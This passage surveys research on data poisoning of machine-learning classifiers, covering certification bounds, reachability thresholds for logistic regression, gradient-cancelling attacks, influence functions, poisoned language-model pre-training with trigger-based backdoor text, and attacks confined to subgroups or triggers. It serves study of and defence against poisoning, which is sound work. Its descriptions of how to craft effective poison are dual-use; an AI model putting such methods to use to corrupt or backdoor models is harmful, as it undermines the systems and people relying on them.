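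Because of the penalty, the victim's problem has exactly one solution, at the point where the pulls of all the examples and the penalty cancel. The researchers replaced the training step with this condition, then rewrote it so that the only non-convex parts were products of two variables. They derived limits on every variable in those products. For example, if there are N records in total and the penalty is λ times the squared length of the weight vector, that length is always below √(N·ln 2/(2λ)), whatever the attacker adds. A general-purpose solver can use such limits to split the problem into smaller regions and discard those that cannot contain the best attack.

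On eight datasets, the new formulation gave substantially lower upper limits than a direct one within the same computing time. The solver still had difficulty proving that any attack was the best possible. The method also measures damage by the logistic loss, so it does not directly measure how many more patients would get a wrong result.

Robustness to label flips is also hard to compute exactly. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who changes training labels to alter the prediction for one test case. They proved that finding a dataset's robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they computed lower and upper bounds instead.

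Other researchers have tried to certify the training procedure itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives sound limits, which no permitted attack can exceed, but they may overstate the danger. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a method that is also complete, meaning it certifies every case that is safe. Mixed-integer problems are NP-hard in general, which probably restricts this method to fairly small models and datasets.

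## Which classifiers an attacker can reach by adding data

Finding the most damaging poison is hard even when the victim trains a linear classifier. An easier approach is to choose a bad classifier first and then ask whether any poison distribution would make training converge to it. In 2023, Lu and colleagues gave a condition that answers this question. For logistic regression, the condition gives a minimum relative budget that anyone with the clean data can calculate without training a model.

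### The gradients have to cancel

Write θ for the full list of a classifier's parameters, which are w and b for a line f(x) = wx + b. The gradient of the training loss, ∇L(θ), lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so it can settle only where the gradient is zero. With clean and poison examples together, that means

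∇L_P(θ) + r·∇L_Q(θ) = 0.

At a bad classifier θ, training on the clean examples alone would move the parameters towards better values, so the gradient from the poisoned examples must exactly cancel the gradient from the clean ones. Lu and colleagues call θ reachable if some admissible Q meets this condition. If the loss is convex, any θ that meets it minimises the training loss. A classifier that is reachable with one budget is also reachable with any larger budget, as long as the attacker can use ordinary records as padding.

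### Least squares can go anywhere

Least squares is the usual way to fit a line to numerical outcomes, such as blood pressures. The loss on one example is ½(f(x) − y)², and its gradient is

(f(x) − y)·x,

where x includes an extra feature that always equals 1, to account for the intercept. If y can be any number, the attacker can make the first factor as large as necessary, with either sign. The poison can therefore pull in any direction with any force, so every θ is reachable with an arbitrarily small poison share. With half as many poison records, each one just has to pull twice as hard. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, Lu and colleagues reached their target at every budget they tried, but the poison lay farther from the clean data when the budget was small.

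This freedom exists only when the outcomes are unbounded. A diagnosis can only be +1 or −1, and with such labels even least squares has a threshold, for much the same reason as logistic regression does.

### Where the logistic threshold comes from

As before, let z = y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The gradient of the logistic loss on one example is −y·x/(1 + e^z). Multiplying each entry by the matching parameter and adding up the results gives

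−z/(1 + e^z).

This number measures how fast the loss on that example rises when all the parameters grow by the same factor, which makes every prediction more confident. If the classifier misclassifies the example, z is negative and the number is positive, with no upper limit. An attacker can therefore add badly misclassified examples to push training towards smaller parameters as strongly as they like.

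Examples that the classifier gets right pull towards larger parameters, but only weakly. A barely correct answer gains little from the scaling, and a very confident one has hardly any loss left to remove. The pull is strongest at z ≈ 1.278, where the number is −0.278. (Setting the derivative to zero gives e^z = 1/(z − 1), and substituting this into z/(1 + e^z) leaves z − 1.)

No average over poison examples can be lower than −0.278 either. Let A be the average of the same number over the clean data, with z calculated from the target classifier. The clean and poison pulls can cancel only if A is at most 0.278r, so the relative budget must satisfy

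r ≥ A/0.278.

If A is negative, larger parameters than the target's fit the clean data better, and the formula gives no minimum. The same argument works for other losses, but the constant changes to 1 for the hinge loss and 0.25 for least squares with labels of ±1.

Lu and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers a budget above the threshold is also enough, provided that the attacker can insert any input. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had shown that two distinct poison examples, repeated as often as necessary, are usually enough to produce a reachable classifier, but their result does not give the number of copies needed.

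In a medical version of an example from Lu and colleagues, three patients have scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the first and last are sick. Logistic regression fits a flat line, f(x) = ln 2, which gives every patient a 2/3 chance of disease. Suppose the attacker wants f(x) = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, which gives every patient an 80% chance.

1. For each sick patient, z is 1.39 and −z/(1 + e^z) is −0.277.
2. For the healthy patient, z is −1.39 and the number is 1.109.
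3. The average A is (1.109 − 0.277 − 0.277)/3 ≈ 0.185.
4. Dividing by 0.278 gives a minimum relative budget of about 0.66.

Counting patients gives nearly the same answer. For a constant prediction of 80%, four in five labels must be positive, so the attacker must add two sick patients to the original three patients, a relative budget of 0.67. The answers differ slightly because the formula assumes the attacker could also change the constant feature.

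### A less confident target is cheaper

The threshold depends on the target classifier's confidence and on which patients it misclassifies. In the screening programme, logistic regression on clean data gives f(x) = 2x − 4.2. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the cut-off from 2.1 to 3, which would lower sensitivity from 46% to 16%.

The classifier f(x) = 2x − 6 has this cut-off. Its A is about 0.167, so the attacker would need a relative budget of at least 60%, or 6,000 poison records for 10,000 clean ones. The classifier f(x) = x − 3 has the same cut-off and gives every patient the same answer as the first, but with less confidence. For this target A is negative, and the attacker can reach it with 100 poison records that have scores between −2 and 8.

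A hospital that calculated the threshold for only the first line would therefore badly misjudge its safety. To show that a budget is harmless, the hospital would have to rule out every line with an unacceptable cut-off.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates an interval for each parameter that is guaranteed to contain every value that poisoning within a given budget could produce. If no classifier with parameters inside those intervals is bad, poisoning within that budget cannot produce a bad one. Like the limits from *Abstract Gradient Training*, the intervals may overstate the danger.

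### Why neural networks need more than the threshold

A neural network turns each input into learned features, and its last layer applies a linear classifier to them. Lu and colleagues applied the same calculation to the last layer, with the features in place of the inputs, to get a minimum budget for a network too. For tasks with more than two classes the constant is larger, about 1.10 for ten classes, which lowers the minimum.

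For a network, meeting this minimum is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the attacker can reach it. The minimum is based on a single number from the last layer, and the same poison examples also have to cancel the gradients in all the earlier layers. Even if every gradient cancels, training may settle somewhere else, because a network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero. The theory can therefore prove that an attacker can't reach a particular network, but not that they can.

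Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the threshold to estimate how hard it is to make a network misclassify one chosen image. In a single step, they changed the trained network's parameters just enough to make it misclassify the image, then calculated the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to reach the altered network. Images that needed less poisoned data by this estimate tended to be easier to attack. The estimate is useful for ranking images, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack on a given image needs that much poisoned data, because other networks that misclassify the image may be reachable with less.

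### Experiments at a 3% budget

Lu and colleagues first tested the threshold on 200 points with two features, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. Every target classifier they chose misclassified all the points. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget was at or above the calculated threshold, but not when it was below.

They then attacked image classifiers. As targets, they used trained classifiers whose parameters they had altered directly to lower accuracy. For each target, they searched for poison images whose gradients came as close as possible to cancelling those of the clean images, an approach they call gradient cancelling. They changed the images but kept the original labels.

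The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each classifier lost after retraining with a relative budget of 3%. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs, with 10 and 200 classes respectively. The earlier attack comes from the same researchers' 2022 paper, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The last column gives the accuracy loss that the target itself would cause.

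| Data and classifier | Accuracy before | Earlier attack | Gradient cancelling | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 70.87 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 20.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 24.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 21.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 24.77 |

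Gradient cancelling damaged every classifier at least twice as much as the earlier attack did, and logistic regression about eight times as much. Attacks in earlier experiments had done little damage, and researchers wondered whether neural networks were naturally resistant. These results suggest that much of the apparent resistance came from weak attacks.

A 3% budget was too small to reach any of the targets. Even with the larger constant for ten classes, the logistic regression target needs a relative budget of at least 29%. Yet the classifier lost 23 points at 3% and 64 points at 10%, compared with 71 for the target. Training had produced other classifiers that also performed badly. The threshold shows when one exact set of parameters is out of reach, but gives very little information about how much harm a smaller budget can do.

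Halving all the parameters of the logistic regression target leaves its answers unchanged, as in the screening example, and cuts its threshold by about half. With the halved target, the loss of accuracy at a 3% budget rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points. The losses for the two neural networks on MNIST also rose, but only by about 3 points. With as much poison as clean data, the halved target led to a loss of 79.6 points for logistic regression. This is more than the target itself would cause, so training must have produced a different classifier.

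Lu and colleagues also tried replacing a random 3% of the training images with poison instead of adding poison to the full set. On MNIST this increased the damage by no more than 0.25 points. That fits the replacement formula, which reduces to the mixture when the removed examples are random.

The biggest weakness of these figures is that the poison images could have pixel values outside the range of real images. When the researchers confined the values to that range, the loss for logistic regression on MNIST fell from 23 points to 11.28, and the losses for the two MNIST networks fell to 3.25 and 5.87. A program that rejects invalid images would therefore remove around half of the damage to logistic regression, even without a defence designed for poisoning.

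### Attacks since 2023

Later researchers have mostly tried to do more damage with realistic inputs. In attacks on logistic regression, Moreira Costa and colleagues kept every feature of the poison records within the range found in the clean training data. With a relative budget of 5%, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points on breast-cancer biopsies, 13.2 on a test for forged banknotes and 26.0 on spam. With 20%, the drop grew to 9.9 points on the biopsies and 28.7 on the banknotes, but hardly changed on spam. These figures may understate the danger, because the search for poison records could stop at a local optimum and miss a stronger attack.

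Many developers with few labelled images take a pre-trained network, keep its features fixed and train only a new last layer. The reachability theory then applies to the last layer much as it does to logistic regression, except that the attacker has to find images that produce the necessary features. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a relative budget of 3% in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. Without restrictions on the images, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 29.5 points. When the poison had to use valid pixel values and resemble real photographs, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

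They then developed a method that works out the harmful features before looking for images that match them. It raised the loss to as much as 14.4 points under the loosest resemblance requirement they tried. Losses were larger, up to 33.5 points with the new method, when the network had learned its features from a different image collection. About a tenth of the poison images in those tests still had abnormally large pixel values, so a simple check would probably catch some of them.

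*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents the clearest advance in attacking networks trained from scratch. Its attack traces the effect of a small change to each poison example through the entire training run to calculate how that change would affect the final network's loss. This tackles the two-level problem directly, without a target classifier, but requires much more computation than training the network once.

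The attacker replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) with images that had only valid pixel values. Accuracy on new images fell from 92.4% to 78%. Under the same restriction, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. The researchers attribute the difference from the 2023 figures to this restriction, which suggests that most of the 13.73-point loss for ResNet-18 depended on images with invalid pixel values.

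For comparison, replacing 2.5% of the data can raise the clean risk of an error-minimising learner by at most 5 percentage points, given enough data. The new attack did almost three times as much damage. It could change the labels as well as the images, even to mixtures of several classes, which may explain some of its advantage over gradient cancelling.

The calculation also requires a training method in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so the researchers had modified the network. Because an attacker can't usually choose the victim's network, the researchers also tried the same poison on a standard version, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop was smaller, but it shows that the poison did not depend entirely on the modifications.

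All these attackers prepare their poison before training begins. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, considered an attacker who can see the network's current parameters and submit new images at every training step. When they used plain gradient descent and poisoned 1% of each batch with only valid images, three of four CIFAR-10 training runs diverged, meaning the parameters never settled and the network became useless. Under Adam, a common training method that rescales each update, the same amount of poison only slowed training and lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. Stricter limits on the images also weakened the attack.

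*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes a similar attack that changes only labels. The attacker intercepts each batch used to train a multi-class logistic regression and chooses label flips that turn the training step away from the direction the original labels would give. Few attackers of a hospital's classifier would have this access, but it is more plausible where many organisations train a shared model and one of them is dishonest.

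The cancellation condition does not cover attackers who react during training. The order of the examples can also matter. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that choosing which 75 MNIST images a network trained on first, without changing any image or label, lowered its accuracy by 1.68 points after the second pass through the data, though the network kept learning. Adding 200 specially made examples did more lasting harm, leaving accuracy about 10 points lower after five passes even though the learner shuffled the data.

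## How the model moves when the share of poison is small

To find classifiers that an attacker could reach far from the clean one, Lu and colleagues used the condition that the clean and poison gradients cancel. When the share of poison is small, the same condition gives how far the clean classifier moves and in which direction.

Let θ₀ be the parameters with the lowest clean loss, so that ∇L_P(θ₀) = 0. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L_P at θ₀, which measures how sharply the clean loss curves upwards around its minimum. Training on the mixture settles at a nearby point θ₀ + d where

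(1 − ε)∇L_P(θ₀ + d) + ε∇L_Q(θ₀ + d) = 0.

For small d, the clean gradient is about Hd, and the poison gradient is about the same as at θ₀. Dropping terms that contain ε times d leaves Hd + εg = 0, so

d ≈ −εH⁻¹g, where g = ∇L_Q(θ₀) − ∇L_P(θ₀).

The second part of g is zero here, so g is the average gradient of the loss on the poison examples at the clean solution. The shift is proportional to the poison share, and it is largest in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat.

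Suppose 1% of the screening programme's training records are poison with a score of 3 and the label "no disease". The formula predicts that logistic regression's slope falls from 2 to 1.60 and its cut-off rises from 2.10 to 2.31. Retraining on the mixture gives a slope of 1.69 and a cut-off of 2.31.

### The influence of a single record

Statisticians have used this calculation since the 1970s to study how sensitive an estimate is to one bad observation. *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019), which applies it to an early type of classifier, traces it to Hampel (1974). Hampel's influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes as a tiny share of the distribution moves to a single point z. For a classifier that minimises a smooth loss, it equals

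−H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ₀),

where ℓ is the loss on one example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) derives the same expression by giving one training example slightly more weight. Adding one record to n − 1 others corresponds to ε = 1/n, as *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) points out.

The first-order shift is therefore ε times the average influence of the poison records. To this order, the records' effects add independently, so an attacker can rank candidate records one by one.

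Among 10,000 screening records, one record with a score of 3 and the label "no disease" raises the cut-off by about 0.002. With the same label, a score of 6 raises it by about 0.005 and a score of 100 by about 0.1. The influence keeps growing with the score. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes an unbounded influence function as a sign of sensitivity to extreme observations, and a bounded one as a sign of local robustness.

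The formula is accurate only when the product of the poison share ε and the influence is small, so a small ε is not enough. In the earlier attack with ten records at a score of 100, ε was only 0.1%, but the product was larger than the slope before poisoning. The formula therefore predicts a slope of −0.9, which would reverse the classifier, while the actual slope after the attack was about 0.6.

### Squared loss with one parameter

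One simple case has an exact solution. A hospital predicts one measurement y from another, x, using the line f(x) = wx, and fits w with the loss ½(wx − y)². The averages of x² over the clean and poison distributions are a_P and a_Q, and the averages of xy are b_P and b_Q.

1. The clean loss has its minimum at w₀ = b_P/a_P.
2. On the mixture, the minimum is at w_ε = [(1 − ε)b_P + εb_Q] / [(1 − ε)a_P + εa_Q].
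3. Subtracting gives w_ε − w₀ = ε(b_Q − w₀a_Q) / [(1 − ε)a_P + εa_Q].
4. For small ε the denominator is close to a_P, so the shift is about ε(b_Q − w₀a_Q)/a_P. This is −εH⁻¹g, with H = a_P and g = w₀a_Q − b_Q.
5. The clean loss is a parabola in w, so the excess clean loss is exactly ½a_P(w_ε − w₀)².

Suppose a_P = 1, w₀ = 1, and every poison record has x = 2 and y = −2. Then g = 8.

| Poison share | Predicted fall in slope | Actual fall | Predicted excess loss | Actual excess loss |
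|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.0032 | 0.0030 |
| 2% | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.0128 | 0.0114 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.615 | 0.320 | 0.189 |

Doubling the share from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the fall in slope and nearly quadruples the excess loss.

The same happens with many parameters. The clean loss has no slope at its minimum, so a small move d costs about ½dᵀHd. Substituting the first-order shift gives an excess clean loss of about

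½ε²·gᵀH⁻¹g.

The quadratic law gives a much smaller value than the worst-case bounds for bounded losses, which are proportional to ε. But it assumes that the attacker keeps the same Q as ε shrinks. With squared loss and unbounded outcomes, an attacker can make up for a smaller share of poison by using more extreme records. The law is therefore reassuring only when something limits how extreme those records can be.

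### What the quadratic law leaves out

The law applies to the clean loss, but other measures of performance can behave differently. In the screening programme, the logistic line has the same cut-off as the Bayes rule, so the clean risk also has zero slope there. With the 1% of poison at a score of 3, the clean risk rises by only 0.15 percentage points. Sensitivity is not at a maximum or minimum at that cut-off, so it falls in proportion to ε, from 46% to 38%. With 0.1% of poison, the clean risk rises by about 0.002 points, but sensitivity falls by almost one point. Errors within a subgroup can grow linearly for the same reason.

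The clean risk can change linearly with the share of poison if training without poison does not exactly minimise it. Suppose the hospital's labels already contain 10% random errors, which put the logistic cut-off at 2.53. Raising the cut-off from 2.53 to 2.63 adds about 0.2 points to the clean risk, compared with 0.04 points for the same increase from 2.10. Lowering it from 2.53 to 2.43 removes about 0.2 points, so a little poison that lowers the cut-off would improve the classifier.

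Early stopping has a similar effect. Suppose a program fits a single number θ with squared loss, the clean data average 1, and the poison averages −1. Training starts from zero and stops after covering 90% of the distance to its target. It ends at 0.9 on clean data and at 0.9 − 1.8ε on the mixture, so the excess clean loss is

0.18ε + 1.62ε².

The linear term is larger for any poison share below 11%. If the poison averaged 3, the linear term would be negative, because the poison would push θ towards the value θ had not yet reached.

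If the loss has jumps, the model may have no first-order shift. In the error-minimising screening programme, for example, the cut-off did not move until there were about 150 poison records. The hinge loss causes less trouble because it has only a corner, which averaging over a continuous range of scores smooths out. The curvature of the averaged loss then comes only from patients whose scores lie exactly at the corner, where y·f(x) = 1.

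The formula fails when the clean loss is flat in some direction, because H then has no inverse. For example, if no clean patient has a particular finding, the clean loss doesn't depend on that finding's weight, so even a tiny share of poison can determine the weight without changing the clean loss. This is part of what makes backdoors possible.

The clean loss can also have zero curvature in some direction at its minimum but still rise away from it. If the clean loss is θ⁴ and the poison loss is ½(θ − 1)², the minimum moves to about (ε/4)^(1/3), and the excess clean loss grows as ε^(4/3). Cutting the poison share to a tenth then reduces the excess loss by a factor of about 20, compared with 100 under the quadratic law.

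### A theorem about whole-number exponents

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, turned the quadratic law into a statement about which exponents are possible. They assume that the clean, poison and evaluation losses are analytic, meaning that each equals its own Taylor series near θ₀. They also assume that the clean training and evaluation losses both have their minimum at θ₀ and curve upwards in every direction there. The proof has three steps:

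1. Training stops where the gradient is zero. Because H has an inverse, the analytic implicit function theorem makes the solution θ_ε a power series in ε, with only whole-number powers.
2. Substituting this series into the evaluation loss gives another power series of the same kind.
3. The evaluation loss has no slope at θ₀, so the linear term vanishes. The leading term is ε² unless g happens to be zero.

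So if an exponent such as 1.3 really persists as ε shrinks, one of the assumptions must fail. In the θ⁴ example, the curvature assumption fails even though every function is analytic. Heavy-tailed data, the explanation they go on to develop, are therefore not the only possible source of fractional exponents.

### Poisoned pre-training runs

A set of language models that Halder and colleagues trained from scratch prompted the theorem. A language model is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, since it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The usual measure of its quality is perplexity, the exponential of its average logarithmic loss, so a small relative rise in perplexity is about equal to the rise in loss.

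The models had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters, and the clean text came from C4, a collection of web pages. The poison was chat-style text in which the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was either random gibberish or a French translation of the start of an English document. The researchers inserted this text between clean documents without removing any. They measured the poison share in tokens and used larger shares than most backdoor studies.

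For each share, they compared the poisoned model with a clean model of the same size after the same amount of training. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

C·ε^a,

where a was usually not a whole number and changed during training. It started near 1. In larger models it then rose above 1, and in smaller ones it fell towards 0, which would mean that the amount of poison hardly mattered. At the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher for larger models.

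The models differ in training length as well as size. The smallest trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion, about twice the 19.9 billion that the researchers' formula gives for a model of its size. Because the exponent changes during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from longer training.

A fractional exponent fitted over a limited range of poison shares is also weak evidence that the excess loss follows a fractional power law. In the early-stopping example, the excess loss was 0.18ε + 1.62ε², which grows by a factor of 17 between shares of 1% and 10%. A power law with an exponent of 1.24 would grow by the same factor. Halder and colleagues include a linear term from early stopping in their analysis, but argue that it does not explain the exponents of the larger models.

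In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) had already added a measure of data quality to the formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and amount of training data. They varied data quality by injecting noise and found that loss changed predictably and that models tolerated moderate corruption. They did not study how the exponent changes during training.

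### Heavy tails and clipping

Halder and colleagues base their explanation on data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Clipping, which replaces every value above a level c with c, can protect a learner from extreme poison. It also discards genuine information, so the best c depends on how much poison there is.

Suppose a hospital estimates its patients' average length of stay, and the fraction who stay longer than u days is 1/u² for every u above 1. The true average is 2 days.

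1. Clipping at c days lowers the average by 1/c.
2. An attacker who submits stays of c days or more can raise the clipped average by about εc.
3. These two errors have the same size when c = 1/√ε, and each is then √ε. With 1% poison, the hospital clips at 10 days and each error is 0.1 days.

The squared error is therefore proportional to ε instead of ε². This is consistent with the theorem, which applies when the training procedure and Q are fixed. Here both change, because the clipping level and the attacker's records become more extreme as ε shrinks.

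More generally, suppose that clipping at c causes an error proportional to c^(−β) and the poison causes one proportional to εc^γ. Setting c = ε^(−1/(β+γ)) balances the two errors, and the excess loss then grows as ε^(2β/(β+γ)). If the fraction of values above u falls as u^(−q), with q above 1, then β is q − 1 and γ is 1, so the exponent is 2 − 2/q. Thinner tails mean a larger q, which brings the exponent close to 2 again.

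Clipping is a reasonable choice for a learner. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves that a version of the trimmed mean, which also limits extreme values, is as accurate as possible when data may have both heavy tails and corrupted values, as long as the variance is finite. The error depends on the tails for other estimators too. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) gives the smallest error that contamination makes unavoidable when estimating an average, which is proportional to ε for normal distributions and to ε√log(1/ε) for the wider class whose tails are about as thin as the normal's.

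### Two exponents from one model

Halder and colleagues then solved a regression problem with many parameters, in which each training example gives information about only one parameter. The sizes of the clean examples follow a heavy-tailed distribution with exponent q. The poison examples have ordinary inputs, but their label errors grow in proportion to the clipping level c. The learner fits least squares to the clipped data, using the best c for the given ε.

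The answer depends on k, the number of parameters per training example. If k stays fixed while ε shrinks, each parameter has only a limited number of clean examples, about 1/k on average. Most parameters receive no poison. A share of about ε/k receive one poison example, which moves them by an amount proportional to c, so the squared error averaged over all parameters is proportional to εc². Clipping costs an amount proportional to c^(−q). Balancing these gives an excess loss with exponent

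q/(q + 2).

If the number of examples per parameter goes to infinity first, every parameter has plenty of both kinds of data. The poison shifts each one by an amount proportional to εc, so its contribution to the squared error is proportional to (εc)². The exponent is then the one from the clipping argument,

2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison share from 1% to 0.01% reduces the excess loss by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, whereas the quadratic law would give a factor of 10,000.

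The order of the limits matters because squared loss is higher when a few parameters have large errors than when the same total error is spread evenly. With plenty of data, each parameter averages its poison with its clean examples before the loss squares the error. With limited data, the loss squares a large error on a few parameters before averaging it with the zeros elsewhere. For q below √5 − 1, about 1.24, clipping becomes the more important difference between the two cases, and the first exponent is larger.

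Real data sets have a fixed k above zero. With 100 examples per parameter, a 10% poison share gives about ten poison examples per parameter, and the ample-data exponent is a reasonable guide. At a 0.01% share, there is only about one poison example for every 100 parameters. An exponent measured at high poison shares can therefore make very small shares look safer than they are.

Halder and colleagues proved both exponents for this regression problem. In their simulations, with finite numbers of parameters and examples and q from 1.5 to 4, the fitted exponents followed the two formulas. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as k increased.

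### From the regression problem to language models

The link to the pre-training runs is a hypothesis. Language-model training doesn't clip its data in this way, but it does stop after a finite time T. Halder and colleagues approximate the loss near a late checkpoint with a quadratic. Training then converges quickly along steep directions and barely moves the model along flat ones. In a direction with curvature λ, the model's response is about 1/λ or T, whichever is smaller, so stopping has much the same effect as clipping 1/λ at T.

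The argument also needs 1/λ to have a heavy tail. Curvature measurements on one model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, gave an estimated tail exponent of about 0.30. These results are strong evidence against a tail that falls faster than any power. The exponent is less certain, because the estimate was still rising, from about 0.23 to 0.32, over the range of curvatures considered reliable, which spans a factor of only about 16.

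Several other assumptions remain untested, including the one about how the poison's effect is split between steep and flat directions. With the choices Halder and colleagues call neutral, a tail exponent of 0.30 implies that perplexity should rise roughly as ε^1.13.

The runs also don't match the derivation, which gives a fractional exponent when training time grows as the poison share shrinks, so that each share is evaluated at its own crossover time. The runs compared different shares after the same amount of training. At a fixed time, the approximation gives a multiple of ε plus a multiple of ε². If both multiples are positive, a fitted exponent must lie between 1 and 2. This could explain the exponents of the larger models, even without heavy tails, but not those of the smaller models whose exponent fell towards 0.

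## Damage confined to a subgroup or to inputs with a trigger

A model's average loss on clean data can stay almost unchanged while its predictions for one kind of patient become far worse. To see by how much, divide the patients into groups. Write β_j for the fraction of patients in group j, and R_j(h) for the probability that classifier h gives one of them a wrong answer. Then

R(h) = β₁R₁(h) + β₂R₂(h) + …

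If an attack makes the classifier wrong about everyone in group j and changes no other answers, the clean risk rises by β_j times the classifier's previous accuracy on that group, so it rises by at most β_j.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of patients and the clean classifier classifies 90% of them correctly. If poisoning makes it misclassify everyone in the group, overall accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points. In a test on 2,000 patients with an accuracy of about 93%, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so a fall of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. But the test would include about 20 members of the group, and a drop from 18 correct answers to none would be hard to miss if somebody counted them separately.

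Corrupting a small group also takes less poison. If every poisoned record resembles group j, the relative budget within that group is r/β_j. An overall budget of 0.5% becomes 50% in a group that makes up 1% of patients.

### Trucks labelled as cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested this kind of attack on a neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars changed only 0.5% of the labels. The network trained on the changed labels classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three training runs, and its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

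The 48 relabelled trucks were about 26% of the roughly 182 in the training set, so the attack was much heavier than it appears from the 0.5% figure. Even so, it is surprising that the failure is so complete, because relabelling a random 26% of a class raises the posterior probability needed to predict that class from 50% to about 68%. That should hardly affect trucks that the network recognised clearly.

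The unchanged accuracy is also odd, because Dahme estimates that losing nearly all the trucks should lower accuracy by about 2.9 points. Both figures can be right only if the clean network already got most trucks wrong, perhaps by calling them buses, or if the network improved on other vehicles after the attack. Calling every recording a car would score 84.4%, and the clean network did not do much better. The results for a 2% attack also list 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set held. The experiment is fairly weak evidence of how few label flips such an attack needs, but the β bound is simple arithmetic and does not depend on it.

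In a second version, Dahme also stamped a small patch on the sound images of the relabelled trucks, intending to create a backdoor. The network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the patch, so the patch added nothing to the effect of the wrong labels.

### Why a group's loss can change in proportion to ε

For a small poison share, the excess clean loss is usually proportional to ε², because the clean loss has no slope at its minimum θ₀. Write L_j for the average loss in group j. The condition at the minimum is

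β₁∇L₁(θ₀) + β₂∇L₂(θ₀) + … = 0.

The weighted gradients cancel, but the individual ones need not be zero. A group that would be better served by different parameters still has a slope at θ₀. When poison moves the parameters by d ≈ −εH⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the clean loss and g the average poison gradient, that group's loss changes by about

∇L_j(θ₀)ᵀd ≈ −ε·∇L_j(θ₀)ᵀH⁻¹g,

which is proportional to ε. The theorem of Halder and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes that the evaluation loss has its minimum at θ₀.

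Weighted by group size, these first-order changes add up to zero. So to this order, whenever poison harms one group, it helps another.

For example, suppose a program predicts the same value θ for every patient's blood measurement y and is trained with the loss ½(θ − y)². The measurement averages 0 in 90% of patients and 1 in the other 10%, so training on clean data gives θ = 0.1. If a fraction ε of the training records are poisoned and average −0.9, the prediction moves to 0.1 − ε.

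| Poison share | Change in loss, large group | Change in loss, small group | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.0001 | +0.0009 | +0.0000005 |
| 1% | −0.00095 | +0.00905 | +0.00005 |

With 1% poison, the small group's loss rises 181 times as much as the average loss. Cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the rise in the small group's loss to about a tenth and the rise in the average loss to a hundredth.

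A more flexible model could make a separate prediction for each group. Each group's gradient would then be zero at θ₀, and the harm would again be quadratic, but in the poison share within the group. If a group makes up 1% of patients and all the poison falls in it, poison that is 0.1% of the whole training set is about 9% of that group's data, which may be too large for the small-ε formula to be accurate.

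### A trigger as an almost empty group

Inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger are a group with β close to zero in the clean distribution, so even complete failure on them barely changes the clean risk. The attacker's success therefore has to be measured on a different distribution. Zhu and colleagues write it as an expected loss,

E[ℓ(f(T(x)), t)], with x drawn from P,

where T(x) is the input with the trigger added and t is the label the attacker wants. Experiments usually report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of triggered test inputs that the classifier gives the label t.

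The contaminated posterior explains how one classifier can satisfy both the victim and the attacker. As before, p(x) and q(x) are the densities of clean and poison inputs. Let π(x) be the clean probability of the label t. If every poison example has the label t, training raises that probability by

(1 − π(x)) · r·q(x) / [p(x) + r·q(x)].

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive an equivalent expression in terms of the density ratio p(x)/q(x). The fraction is close to zero where clean data are plentiful, so the classifier behaves normally there, but it is close to one where clean data are almost absent, so the poison examples determine its output.

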